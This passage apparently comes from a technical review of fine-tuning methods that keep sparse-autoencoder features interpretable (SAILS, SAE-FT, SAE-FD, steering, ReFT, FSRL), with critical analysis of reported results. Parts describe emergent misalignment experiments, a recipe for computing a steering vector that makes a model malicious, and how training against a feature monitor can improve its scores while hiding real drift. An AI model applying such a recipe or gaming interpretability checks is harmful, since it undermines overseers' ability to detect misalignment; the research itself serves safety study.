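| Original model | 52.8% / 0.431 | 57.6% / 0.411 | 62.0% / 0.674 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 88.0% / 0.392 | 94.2% / 0.390 | 90.6% / 0.545 |
| Full fine-tuning | 89.2% / 0.321 | 92.2% / 0.313 | 92.8% / 0.339 |
| LoRA | 87.6% / 0.362 | 92.4% / 0.350 | 92.0% / 0.652 |
| SAILS | 96.8% / 0.366 | 99.6% / 0.404 | 99.2% / 0.670 |

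SAILS had the highest safety rate on all three models, slightly above the developers' instruction-tuned versions (94.6%, 98.2% and 97.8%). On Gemma-2-9B, it also reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack to 13.1%, compared with 20.3% for LoRA.

The capability scores for the Gemma models are suspiciously low. Three of the five benchmarks have four options per question and two have two, so guessing would average 0.35 if the score is a plain average of accuracies. On Gemma-2-9B, that would put LoRA at chance, full fine-tuning below it, and the original model barely above it. The scoring may be faulty, so SAILS's advantage over LoRA (0.404 versus 0.350) deserves little weight. The Llama scores look more plausible, and SAILS beats LoRA by only 0.018 on that model.

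Poor answers can also raise the safety rate. When a user asked for instructions on smuggling drugs, the SAILS-trained model asked about the user's favourite superhero. Wang, Ma and colleagues count such changes of subject as one of the model's refusal patterns.

The SAILS ablations don't include a run that starts B from 16 random perpendicular directions of the same length, which would be the most informative comparison. In ordinary LoRA, B starts at zero, so A receives no gradient on the first step. In SAILS, B starts from feature directions, so A receives a gradient immediately. Either the choice of directions or the earlier gradient could explain SAILS's lead over LoRA. In the rank ablation, the safety rate rose from 86.2% at rank 1 to 96.8% at rank 16, then fell to 92.4% at rank 32. The paper presents the rise as support for its first theorem, but a higher rank also gives the adapter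 more parameters to train.

It is also unclear how much of the adapter was initialized from features. According to the settings, it was applied to one attention matrix in each of four layers of Gemma-2-2B. At rank 16, that is 4 × 73,728, or about 295,000 parameters. This is 0.01% of the model, but the reported share is 0.24%. If the rest of the adapter was on other matrices or in other layers, most of it may have been initialized like ordinary LoRA.

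### A starting point is not a constraint

The ordinary loss does not keep B in the chosen subspace once training begins. Each column starts with a length of 0.1 spread over 2,304 numbers, so a typical entry is about 0.002. At the learning rate of 0.00005, about 40 full-sized steps in the same direction would move an entry that far, and one pass through the training data takes about 3,600 steps. Successive gradients often point in different directions, but the starting point still only weakly constrains B.

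Wang, Ma and colleagues report in an appendix that the average angle between B's initial and final subspaces was 41° on Gemma-2-2B, 54° on Gemma-2-9B and 44° on Llama-3.1-8B. A direction that turns 54° away from a subspace keeps only 35% of its squared length inside it. They acknowledge that this rotation limits how strictly the finished adapter can be interpreted, since the feature labels describe B's initial subspace.

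SAILS has an optional extra loss to reduce this turning, which averages the following over the chosen layers:

‖(I − UUᵀ)h‖²

With it, the angles fell to between 10° and 13°. On Gemma-2-2B, the safety rate fell from 96.8% to 95.2%. Wang, Ma and colleagues report no repeated runs, so a drop this small may be noise.

This loss penalizes the part of the activation outside the subspace, whether or not fine-tuning put it there. Suppose the only chosen direction is the Arabic one, (0.6, 0.8). The original activation (2.6, 0.8) has a component of (1.28, −0.96) outside the subspace, so the penalty is 1.28² + 0.96² = 2.56 before training. Training could lower the penalty by erasing what the model represents about citations. In Gemma-2-2B, the penalty covers 2,288 of the 2,304 dimensions, which contain nearly everything the model represents. The loss therefore keeps the adapter close to its labels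 by penalizing all the other features.

Penalizing the change, ‖(I − UUᵀ)(h − h⁰)‖², would avoid this because the unchanged model would have a penalty of zero. A baseline in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* uses this penalty with 16 PCA directions. In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to weights. To make Gemma-2-2B forget knowledge useful for cyberattacks, they build U from the decoder directions of 1,024 latents and penalize ‖(I − UUᵀ)(p − p₀)‖², where p₀ is a weight matrix's starting value. The trained matrices read from the residual stream, so U limits which features trigger the change but not what the matrices write. With either penalty, the change can still leave the subspace if that lowers the task loss enough.

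### Enforcing the subspace

A hard constraint removes the choice. One way is to set B = U, freeze it and train only A, so that every change in the layer's output is a combination of the chosen directions. The other is to project each gradient onto the subspace before using it:

W ← W − η UUᵀ∇L(W)

The matrix in the masking example has input (2, 1), output (2.6, 0.8), and gradient rows (0.5, 0.25) and (−2, −1). With η = 0.1, an ordinary step shifts the output by (−0.125, 0.5), which lowers the citation latent from 2 to 1.5 and raises the Arabic latent from 1 to 1.625. If U is the single column (0.6, 0.8), then UUᵀ has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and the projected gradient has rows (−0.78, −0.39) and (−1.04, −0.52). The projected step shifts the output by (0.195, 0.26), which is 0.325 × (0.6, 0.8), so the Arabic latent rises from 1 to 1.325 and the citation latent stays at 2.

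*PhysGuard* (2026), which presents a method for fine-tuning networks that simulate physics, warns that projecting gradients doesn't guarantee the optimizer's steps obey the projection. Adam, the basis of AdamW, rescales each gradient entry separately. On its first step, it would move all four weights here by about 0.1 and shift the output by (0.3, 0.3), raising the citation latent to 2.075. The developer has to project the finished step, as with masks, or freeze B.

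In the example, adding the Arabic direction doesn't directly change the citation latent's score, because that latent's encoder row, (1, −0.75), is perpendicular to it. In a real dictionary most rows aren't perpendicular to the direction being written, so writing one feature also affects others, as with any rank-1 adapter. A developer who mainly wants to protect certain latents should instead project the update away from their encoder rows, so that it can't directly change their scores. SaLoRA similarly multiplies the adapter's output by a fixed matrix I − UUᵀ, with U taken from the layer's outputs on harmful prompts, so the adapter can't write along the directions in U.

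As with ordinary LoRA, these limits apply only at the adapted matrix, not in later layers. Gemma 2 even normalizes the attention output before adding it to the residual stream. This step rescales each coordinate separately, so it somewhat changes a direction copied into B.

Freezing B also makes the adapter easier to interpret. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) points out that BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA) for any invertible matrix M. An ordinary adapter above rank 1 can therefore make the same update with different columns in B, so the columns have no fixed meaning. Freezing B with the original decoder directions as its columns, without PCA, removes this ambiguity, so each number in Ax is the amount of one labelled feature that the adapter adds.

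Freezing one of the adapter's matrices can reduce accuracy substantially at low rank. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth (2026), in *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?*, froze either A or B at singular vectors of the original weights and trained the other matrix. They taught Llama-3.2-1B to produce a fixed output format at rank 2. LoRA with both matrices trainable reached 80.1% accuracy. With A frozen, accuracy was 77.1% or 78.3%, depending on which singular vectors they used, but with B frozen it was 65.0% or 57.9%. At rank 8, on a science question set, freezing B still did about 7 points worse than freezing A. The gap mostly narrowed at higher ranks, and they detected no gap at rank 256 under one published training recipe.

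Directions chosen for the task might work better than singular vectors, which aren't features. But Wang, Ma and colleagues initialize B from features because earlier research found that B matters more than A in adaptation, so freezing B also restricts adaptation more than freezing A would. *CSULoRA* (2026) offers a compromise for finished adapters by leaving the part of an update inside an estimated safety subspace intact and shrinking the rest instead of discarding it.

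### Comparisons with random directions

As with circuit masks, researchers need a random control, in this case a random subspace of the same size. No study seems to have used one for an adapter confined to SAE directions, but some have for directions from other sources. *PhysGuard* takes its directions from Fisher scores. It reduced forgetting on four network designs, while random subspaces of the same size gave results close to ordinary fine-tuning. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) projects finished updates onto directions derived from safety training and uses two kinds of random subspace as controls.

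*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the closest test using directions that researchers have interpreted. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical responses under two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a careful speaker. The leading singular vectors of the activation differences gave a small "persona" subspace. Fine-tuning the model on bad advice in a narrow domain then made 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout training reduced this to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same rank gave 27.5%.

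That control is limited because a few random directions out of 5,120 carry very little of an activation, so removing them would rarely matter. Nadaf didn't test a random subspace that carried as much of the activation as the persona subspace. The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to zero. Part of that fall was inevitable because the task was to give bad advice, and Nadaf scored it on the same alignment scale.

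Projecting the persona subspace out of the weight gradients barely changed misalignment (26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the projection), and the model learned the narrow task nearly as well. Keeping only the part of the gradient inside the subspace gave 11.5% misalignment and a task score of 0.507. A strict version of SAILS would use this kind of hard constraint. These runs trained two kinds of matrix rather than seven, so they aren't directly comparable with the activation runs.

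Nadaf also examined adapters that other researchers had trained on bad advice, and found that the persona directions made up only 0.3% of the total weight change. A model can apparently learn to use a feature more without writing much along the feature's own direction, presumably because later layers can produce the feature from other outputs. SAILS copies decoder directions into B on the assumption that the direction representing a concept is also the right direction for the update, but this assumption mostly failed in Nadaf's experiments.

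## Penalizing changes to features during training

A constraint on what an adapter writes can miss the change that matters, as Nadaf's persona experiments suggest. A penalty acts on the result instead. The developer lets the weights train freely and adds a term to the loss:

L = L_task + λR

The penalty R grows as the model moves away from its anchor, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Training will still make any change that lowers the task loss by more than it raises λR, so the penalty discourages drift but doesn't prevent it.

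### Penalties that ignore features

The older penalties measure change in the weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from 2017, uses

R = Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is weight i at the end of the old task and Fᵢ is its Fisher score on that task. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, tried it on Gemma-2 9B with TRACE, a benchmark of eight tasks that the model learns one after another. With λ at 100, the model kept about 90% of its score on each task to the end of the sequence. With λ at 10,000 it kept 99%, but its average score straight after learning a task was 0.412, compared with 0.564 for a model trained with no penalty. They attribute this partly to superposition. In Gemma-2 9B the output direction of the median neuron involves between 500 and 1,350 SAE features, depending on the layer, so protecting its weights for the sake of one feature also holds back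 hundreds of others.

L2SP is simpler. It sets every Fᵢ to 1 and measures distance from the pretrained weights. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, compared it with a penalty on activations that they call LDIFS:

R = (1/N) Σ ‖Φ(xⱼ) − Φ⁰(xⱼ)‖²

Here Φ(xⱼ) is a vector that joins the current model's activations from several layers for training image xⱼ, and Φ⁰(xⱼ) is the same vector for a frozen copy of the anchor. They fine-tuned CLIP on photographs of house numbers, then trained new linear classifiers on its activations for eight other datasets. Average accuracy on those datasets fell by 8.73 points with no penalty, 2.11 with L2SP and 0.29 with LDIFS. Accuracy on the house numbers was 97.5%, 96.5% and 97.0%, respectively. When they fine-tuned on satellite images, the weights moved further with LDIFS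 than with L2SP, but the activations stayed closer to their original values.

Because the classifiers were new, these scores measure forgetting and not whether old labels still apply. The result is slightly at odds with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that activation change predicts forgetting poorly, though keeping activations from changing may prevent forgetting even if changes in them don't always cause it.

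The plainest activation penalty uses one layer, R = ‖h¹ − h⁰‖², and is usually just called L2.

WiSE-FT needs no penalty at all. The developer fine-tunes normally and then averages the weights with the original ones:

θ = (1 − α)θ⁰ + αθ¹

The model with averaged weights is the anchor at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. Because the network is nonlinear, averaging weights isn't the same as averaging activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, the model with averaged weights had a CKA of 0.83 with the anchor, whereas averaging the two models' image representations gave 0.67.

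### SAE-FT line by line

Unlike these methods, Morelli and colleagues' SAE-FT is designed to treat a change to a labelled feature differently from any other change. The developer first trains a TopK SAE on the anchor's image representations, without class labels, and then freezes it. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the representation has 512 dimensions and the SAE has 2,048 latents, 16 of which are active per image.

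During fine-tuning, each batch of images goes through both the current model and a frozen copy of the anchor. The SAE encodes both representations, giving codes z¹ and z⁰, and the loss compares these codes. Each step takes 0.4% longer than with plain L2, which also needs the frozen copy.

The loss always includes a residual term:

R_resid = ‖(h¹ − h⁰) − W_dec(z¹ − z⁰)‖²

It compares how far the representation moved with how far the SAE's reconstruction of it moved. If the two agree, the dictionary accounts for the whole change. To this Morelli and colleagues add one of two terms. The sparse-change term is the sum of |zₖ¹ − zₖ⁰| over all latents, so it penalizes every change in strength. The addition term, which they prefer, penalizes only latents that were off in the anchor:

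R_add = (1/p) Σ (1 − mₖ)|zₖ¹|

where p is the number of latents and mₖ is 1 if latent k was active in the anchor for that image and 0 otherwise. Each term has its own weight.

Suppose a dictionary has six latents and an image's anchor code is (2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). If fine-tuning changes the code to (3, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0), the addition term is zero because both active latents were already on, while the sparse-change term would be 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If fine-tuning instead switches on the third latent at strength 3, giving (2, 1, 3, 0, 0, 0), the addition term is 3/6 = 0.5 before weighting.

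The formula doesn't penalize switching a latent off. But a TopK code has a fixed number of active latents, so one can switch off only if another switches on. If this dictionary allowed only two, the third latent would replace the second, and (2, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0) would again have a penalty of 0.5. Morelli and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the penalty effectively locks the set of active features. A latent that switches on at strength 0.1 adds only 0.1/6, or about 0.017, to the penalty. The penalty also has no gradient for a latent just below the cutoff, because that latent is still at zero. In the trained model, 22% of the anchor's active latents were no longer active.

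### What the residual term limits

Morelli and colleagues describe the residual term as minimizing the part of the change that lies outside the dictionary's span, which no combination of its directions can produce. But 2,048 learned directions in a 512-dimensional space will almost certainly span the whole space, so the penalty would always be zero.

The three-direction dictionary from the Arabic footnote example shows the real limit. The activation (0.6, 0.8) is one unit of "Arabic text". The encoder's scores for citations, Arabic and Hollywood are 0, 1 and −0.2, and negative scores become zero, so the code is (0, 1, 0). Suppose fine-tuning subtracts 0.1 times the citation direction, which moves the activation to (0.5, 0.8). The scores become −0.1, 1 and −0.1, so the code and the reconstruction stay the same. The residual term is therefore the full squared length of the change, 0.1² = 0.01,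 even though the change lies exactly along a direction in the dictionary.

So the limit comes from the sparse encoder. Rearranging the formula shows what the term measures:

(h¹ − h⁰) − W_dec(z¹ − z⁰) = (h¹ − W_dec z¹) − (h⁰ − W_dec z⁰)

Each bracket on the right is the SAE's reconstruction error for one of the models. The residual term therefore penalizes any change in the SAE's error on each image.

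How much freedom this leaves can also be worked out. Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, point out that a TopK encoder is linear as long as the same latents stay active. Let W_A hold the encoder rows of an image's 16 active latents and D_A their decoder directions. Then

R_resid = ‖(I − D_A W_A)(h¹ − h⁰)‖²

A change perpendicular to all 16 encoder rows leaves the code unchanged and is penalized by its full squared length, as under plain L2. Such changes span at least 496 of the 512 dimensions. The representation can move without penalty only within the remaining dimensions, of which there are at most 16, and those directions differ from image to image. SAE-FT is thus close to an L2 penalty that exempts a few directions for each image, along features the image already had.

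### How SAE-FT compares with plain L2

Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet and four shifted versions, including sketches, artistic renditions and unusually difficult photographs.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Average on shifted tests | Feature overlap | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 68.3% | 59.5% | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 0.19 | 1.28 |
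| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| L2 | 82.8% | 64.5% | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 0.78 | 0.25 |

They took the accuracies for ordinary fine-tuning and WiSE-FT from earlier papers, so those two rows may combine figures from different training runs.

SAE-FT is only marginally more accurate than L2, as Morelli and colleagues acknowledge. Its results varied by about 0.1 points across three runs. Raising λ from 50 to 90 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 83.2% to 82.5% and raised the shifted average from 64.3% to 64.7%, so a slightly different setting matters more than the choice between the two methods. Penalizing the sum of absolute changes gave 82.8% on ImageNet and a shifted average of 64.3%, while a penalty built from 16 PCA directions gave 82.6% and 64.5%. On four other image datasets, without further training, L2 and SAE-FT both averaged 87.8%.

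SAE-FT also depends heavily on its dictionary. Halving or doubling the dictionary's width, or using 8 or 32 active latents instead of 16, lowered the shifted average to between 60.7% and 62.4%. All four variants did worse than L2, which doesn't use a dictionary. Morelli and colleagues didn't retune the penalty weights for these variants, and retuning might recover some of the loss.

The feature basis seems to help more when the anchor is bad at the new task. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the original CLIP scores only 11.0 on the shifted test set (macro F1, averaged over species, out of 100). L2 reached 34.7, slightly below the 35.6 of ordinary fine-tuning, while SAE-FT reached 38.1. On the unshifted test set, L2 scored 48.1 and SAE-FT 49.6. This fits the calculation above, since a model that has to change a lot benefits from being able to change in some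 directions without penalty. However, the evidence is thin, because SAE-FT's shifted score varied by 1.6 between runs, and the two methods tied on both tests for a second dataset, of satellite images.

For interpretability, the difference in overlap matters more. Of the 16 latents active in the anchor, about 12 or 13 stay active under SAE-FT and about 11 under L2. Their strengths change more, however, because SAE-FT deliberately leaves them unconstrained. In one image of a pirate ship, the anchor's strongest latent was for schooners, and the model classified the ship as a schooner. After SAE-FT, the pirate-ship latent was the strongest and the model classified the image correctly. A researcher could still understand the active latents by reading their labels, but a monitor that raises an alarm whenever some latent exceeds a fixed strength might no longer work without recalibration.

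The penalty also covers only CLIP's final image representation. Earlier layers can change in any way that later layers compensate for, as in the thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues, so SAE-FT doesn't protect probes or circuits inside the network. Mukhoti and colleagues report that preserving last-layer features alone does little even to prevent forgetting, which is why LDIFS uses several layers. Morelli and colleagues found that penalizing changes to the final layer was enough in their tests, perhaps because ImageNet's thousand classes cover much of what the other datasets contain. They didn't try using an SAE at every layer.

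Neither table entry for SAE-FT shows that an SAE's directions are better than arbitrary ones. Faber and colleagues tested this in a related method for image models that learn ten groups of classes in turn. After each group, they train a new SAE on the representations of stored images, find the directions to which its encoder is most sensitive for each image, and penalize later movement along them. As a control, they replaced these directions with the same number of random directions, PCA directions, or directions from the old classifier's weights.

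| Directions penalized | Bird species | ImageNet-R | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.7% | 61.1% | 71.7% |
| PCA | 71.6% | 61.4% | 75.0% |
| Old classifier | 67.3% | 56.7% | 77.3% |
| SAE | 72.6% | 61.4% | 76.1% |

The SAE directions clearly beat random ones only on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where the old classifier's directions did even better. Replaying stored images without the penalty gave 64.2%, 52.9% and 45.6%, so the penalty with random directions accounted for most of the improvement, although the penalized models also kept more stored data. These SAEs had fewer latents than the representation had dimensions, and Faber and colleagues do not claim that their directions match concepts. The experiment therefore tests SAE geometry as a way to prevent forgetting, without a labelled dictionary to preserve.

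When training changes an activation from h⁰ to h¹, the output of an old linear probe with weights w changes by w·(h¹ − h⁰). A penalty on a few directions controls only the part of that change that lies along them, and the probe may depend mostly on other directions. Faber and colleagues' bound on how far an old classifier's output can move includes a separate term for change along the unpenalized directions, but they did not estimate that term.

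### Training on the measure

SAE-FT trains directly on quantities that researchers use to check for drift. Its addition term falls as feature overlap rises, and its residual term holds fixed the SAE errors used to calculate FVU. Morelli and colleagues then computed overlap and FVU with the same SAE they had trained against. SAE-FT's overlap of 0.78 is therefore weaker evidence of low drift than the same score would be for a model trained without the SAE, such as the L2 model, which scored 0.67.

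The scores could improve while the labels become less accurate. Because the penalty applies to new latents but not to reweighting, the easiest way to represent something new is to change the strengths of latents that are already active. Suppose two kinds of ship both activate latents for "sails" and "wooden hull". Training could teach the model to set sails high and hull low for one kind, and the reverse for the other, regardless of what the picture shows. Overlap would be 1 and the residual term could be zero, but the strength of "sails" would no longer indicate how prominent the sails are. The pirate-ship image could show a real change of emphasis or a mild case of this problem, and overlap can't distinguish the two.

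A researcher can check whether SAE-FT's higher overlap depends on the SAE used in its penalty by training a second SAE on the anchor's activations. The second SAE should have a different random start, preferably a different width, and no role in the fine-tuning loss. After fine-tuning, the researcher freezes it and uses it to compute overlap and FVU for the SAE-FT and L2 models. If SAE-FT still has the higher overlap, it has preserved something that isn't specific to one dictionary. If it doesn't, the penalty has mainly made the model fit the SAE used in the loss. Morelli and colleagues don't report this test, though their SAE took under 14 minutes to train, plus 56 minutes to store the representations.

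Separately trained SAEs often learn different features, so the second SAE is a reasonably independent check, although a label shared by both dictionaries can fail in the same way in each. Researchers should also look at which new images activate a latent most strongly in the fine-tuned model and see whether its label still describes them. Probes trained on the anchor provide another test that the penalty never used. Any check used to choose λ also becomes a training target, so the final evaluation needs at least one check that wasn't used for tuning.

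### Feature penalties in language models

Two groups applied similar penalties to language models in 2026. In *SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the developer stores the model's last-layer activations on 200 examples after each task. While the model learns later tasks, the loss penalizes differences between the SAE's codes for the stored activations and its codes for the current ones. One penalty term is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two codes, computed before ReLU. The other is the average squared change in the latents that were active when the developer stored the example.

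This nearly reverses SAE-FT's priorities. In the six-latent example, if inactive scores are zero, changing the strengths from (2, 1) to (3, 0.5) adds 0.04 to the cosine term and (1² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.625 to the strength term, or 0.67 in total. Switching on a new latent at strength 3 adds 0.40 to the cosine term and nothing to the strength term. Only the strength term leaves inactive features entirely free for new tasks, although Zhang and colleagues say this of their whole method. Their penalty is more suitable than SAE-FT's for a monitor that reads strengths.

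They also compared matching SAE codes with matching raw activations, a comparison the CLIP results call for. On Vicuna-7B, the average score after eight TRACE tasks was 53.5% with SAE codes and 51.3% with raw activations. On Mistral-7B the scores were closer, at 57.1% and 56.8%, but performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 1.5 points with SAE codes and 3.3 with raw activations. The SAE was not the only difference between the two versions, because the raw version used only squared distance, without a cosine term. The frozen SAE explained over 99% of the variance in held-out activations at the start and more than 90% of activation variance throughout the sequence. This is far from the collapse in unconstrained CLIP, but the unexplained share could have grown almost tenfold, and the check again used the same SAE as the loss.

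Ning and colleagues set a limit for each feature separately. For every latent i they measure the average change in its strength, dᵢ, and penalize only the excess over a budget ε:

R_protect = (1/F) Σ pᵢ max(0, dᵢ − ε)²

F is the number of latents, and pᵢ is close to 1 for features that the new task doesn't use and close to 0 for those it does. A budget on the average drift over all features would be much weaker, because with 16,384 latents, an average of 0.01 would allow 16 of them to change by 10 units each if the rest didn't change.

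A second version stores old activations, as SAE-FD does, and protects every latent on those activations. It compares the encoder's scores before the threshold, so it also acts on latents that are off but close to switching on, which SAE-FT's addition term can't do. The table gives the average score over all tasks at the end of the sequence. MedCL is a series of ten biomedical tasks.

| Method | Gemma-2 9B, TRACE | Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE | Gemma-2 9B, MedCL |
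|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.379 | 0.556 | 0.482 |
| EWC | 0.524 | 0.564 | 0.477 |
| Feature budgets, nothing stored from old tasks' data | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.501 |
| SAE-FD | 0.565 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| Feature budgets, stored activations | 0.559 | 0.601 | 0.620 |

On Gemma and TRACE, the data-free version beats EWC by no more than the variation between runs. The comparison also omits a plain penalty on activations, the baseline that nearly matched SAE-FT on images. None of these scores measures whether the feature labels are correct.

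The method of Ning and colleagues includes a guide term that penalizes the features a task uses if they move too little, to stop the model from avoiding drift by learning nothing. In a single-run test on TRACE, removing this term lowered the data-free version's score from 0.538 to 0.480. A developer who wants the dictionary's labels to stay accurate would probably still have to remove it, because it encourages drift in the features that the new task relies on.

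## Steering activations and leaving the weights alone

Penalties slow feature drift, but training still overwrites the old weights. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and, in its simplest form, adds one fixed vector to a layer's output. In a well-known early case described in Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers amplified a Claude 3 Sonnet feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model started talking about the bridge.

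### Computing a steering vector

A developer can take the steering vector from an SAE's dictionary or compute it from contrasting examples. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes how to compute a vector that makes a model malicious. The model answers each question twice, once under an instruction to be evil and once under a neutral instruction. A judge scores both answers for malice, and the researchers keep the pair only if the evil-instructed answer scores at least 50 and the neutral one scores below 50. They then average a layer's activations over the tokens of each kept answer. The vector v is the mean for the malicious answers minus the mean for the neutral ones.

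A vector computed this way includes every average difference between the two sets. In the Arabic footnote example, a clean comparison of Arabic with other texts would give (0.6, 0.8), the Arabic direction. If the Arabic texts also had half a unit more of the citation feature, the result would be (1.1, 0.8). Adding that vector would raise the Arabic latent by 1 and the citation latent by 0.5.

The developer also has to choose a strength α. In the GPT-4o experiments on the "toxic persona" latent, Wang and colleagues set each latent's strength to the highest value that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

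Steering with a fixed vector is equivalent to a very small change in the weights. If a layer computes h = Wx + b, where the bias b is the same for every input, then

h + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

so adding αv at every token has the same effect as changing the bias. *Why Steering Works* (2026) uses this to describe steering and fine-tuning with one formula, in which LoRA changes only W, steering changes only b, and ordinary fine-tuning of a layer changes both. The equivalence fails if the developer adds the vector only at some tokens, such as those of the response.

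### What the old analysis still covers

As with an unmerged LoRA adapter, switching the vector off restores the original model exactly, and the old analysis applies again.

Another advantage of a fixed vector is that, even while it is switched on, the layers before the steered one process a given text exactly as they did without it. At the steered layer, a researcher can recover the original code by subtracting αv from the activation and running the old SAE on the remainder. If the developer steers several layers, this works only at the first.

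Later layers respond nonlinearly to the added vector, so subtracting a constant cannot remove its effect there, and any of their latents may change. The guarantee that the old analysis can be recovered therefore applies to the model with steering off, but users interact with the model with steering on.

Developers who release a model's weights can't make users run steering code, so they may write the intervention into the weights instead. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tests how later fine-tuning of all the weights affects such an edit. Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, yet in some cases much of the steered behaviour disappeared. The paper recommends steering at run time where possible, because the developer can then recompute the steering vector after each fine-tune.

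### Interventions learned by training

A developer can also train the intervention and keep the model frozen. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT), from 2024, replaces an activation h with

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The r rows of R are perpendicular unit vectors. Rh gives the coordinates of the activation h along those rows, and ReFT replaces them with the learned values Wh + b. The part of h perpendicular to the rows stays the same. Training adjusts R, W and b, which together have few parameters when r is small.

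When ReFT replaces the coordinate along a feature's direction, the feature's resulting strength can differ from the new coordinate. Let R be the single Arabic direction (0.6, 0.8), and suppose training sets W to zero and b to 2. The activation (2.6, 0.8) has a coordinate of 2.2 along this direction, although its Arabic strength is only 1, because the two units of citation contribute the other 1.2. ReFT lowers the coordinate to 2, giving (2.48, 0.64), and the Arabic strength falls to 0.8. Someone who read b = 2 as "set Arabic to 2" would have expected it to rise.

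A prototype called ISaeRFT instead learns a multiplier sᵢ for each SAE latent. With the SAE's reconstruction error added back, the activation h becomes h + Σ(sᵢ − 1)zᵢφᵢ, where zᵢ is latent i's activation and φᵢ is its decoder direction. A multiplier has no effect when its latent is off, so each change applies only where the labelled feature is present. A multiplier also seldom receives a gradient if its latent is rarely active. The prototype has not yet produced a major result.

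In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train one fixed vector per layer in each of four base models. The steered models matched the accuracy of fully fine-tuned ones and in several cases exceeded it. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers of width 1,152, so one vector per layer would amount to 29,952 trainable numbers.

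Such small interventions are also easier to study. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), the last layer's vector mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with words such as "To" or "Step". The vector one layer earlier left attention patterns largely intact, but this is weak evidence that it preserved the model's structure, because only one later layer had attention it could disturb. The vectors also worked in other models of the same family.

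Steering can compete with fine-tuning because a weight change ΔW shifts a layer's output by ΔWx, and an intervention that adds the same shift has the same effect on everything that follows. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives this equivalence for small changes and concludes that the best place to intervene is the output of a whole transformer block. Averaged over tasks and models, steering there came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy while training 0.04% as many parameters, and it outperformed both ReFT and LoRA. But an intervention that can reproduce fine-tuning's effect on activations can also reproduce its drift in later layers. Freezing the weights makes this drift reversible but doesn't prevent it.

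### FSRL: training an adapter to adjust labelled latents

Feature steering with reinforcement learning (FSRL) is the most fully documented attempt to keep a learned intervention interpretable. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *The Anatomy of Alignment* to study what a model learns from preference data, meaning pairs of responses with one marked as better. They froze two of Google's instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, along with Google's sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and trained an adapter that adjusts the SAE's latents at layer 12.

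For each token, the adapter reads the activation x and computes a score for every latent, u = W_a x + b_a. A soft threshold turns each score into a change:

vᵢ = sign(uᵢ) × max(|uᵢ| − τᵢ, 0)

If τ is 0.5, a score of 2 gives a change of 1.5, a score of −0.3 gives 0 and a score of −1.2 gives −0.7. Strong scores raise or lower a latent, and weak ones don't change it. Training adjusts the thresholds and also penalizes the total size of the changes. The trained adapters changed an average of 95 latents per token in the 2B model and 58 in the 9B model.

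The steered activation is

x′ = x + W_dec(ReLU(z + v) − z)

where z is the original code. The ReLU stops a latent from going below zero, so a change of −0.7 lowers a latent at 0.4 only to 0. Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in x unchanged.

Ferrao and colleagues show that this is close to a LoRA update that varies with the input. Suppose the adapter changes k latents for some token. For nearby activations that change the same k latents, and ignoring the ReLU, the result is

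x′ = x + D A x + c

where D holds the k decoder directions, A holds the matching k rows of W_a, and c is constant. A later matrix W then outputs

Wx′ = (W + WDA)x + Wc

WDA has rank at most k, like LoRA's BA. But LoRA learns its output directions during training and uses the same ones for every token, while FSRL takes them from the dictionary and selects them separately for each token. The proof assumes a network without residual connections, so for a real transformer it is more an analogy than an exact result.

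The adapter is much larger than a typical LoRA. In the 2B model, W_a has about 151 million entries (65,536 latents times 2,304 dimensions), roughly 2,000 times as many as a rank-16 LoRA for one of that model's matrices.

### Preference loss fell while the text collapsed

Despite FSRL's name, its training loss is SimPO, which is calculated on fixed pairs of responses:

L = −log σ(β(ℓ₊ − ℓ₋) − γ)

ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are the average log-probabilities per token of the better and the worse response, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Ferrao and colleagues set β to 10 and γ to 5. A model that gave both responses the same average log-probability would have a loss of about 5.0.

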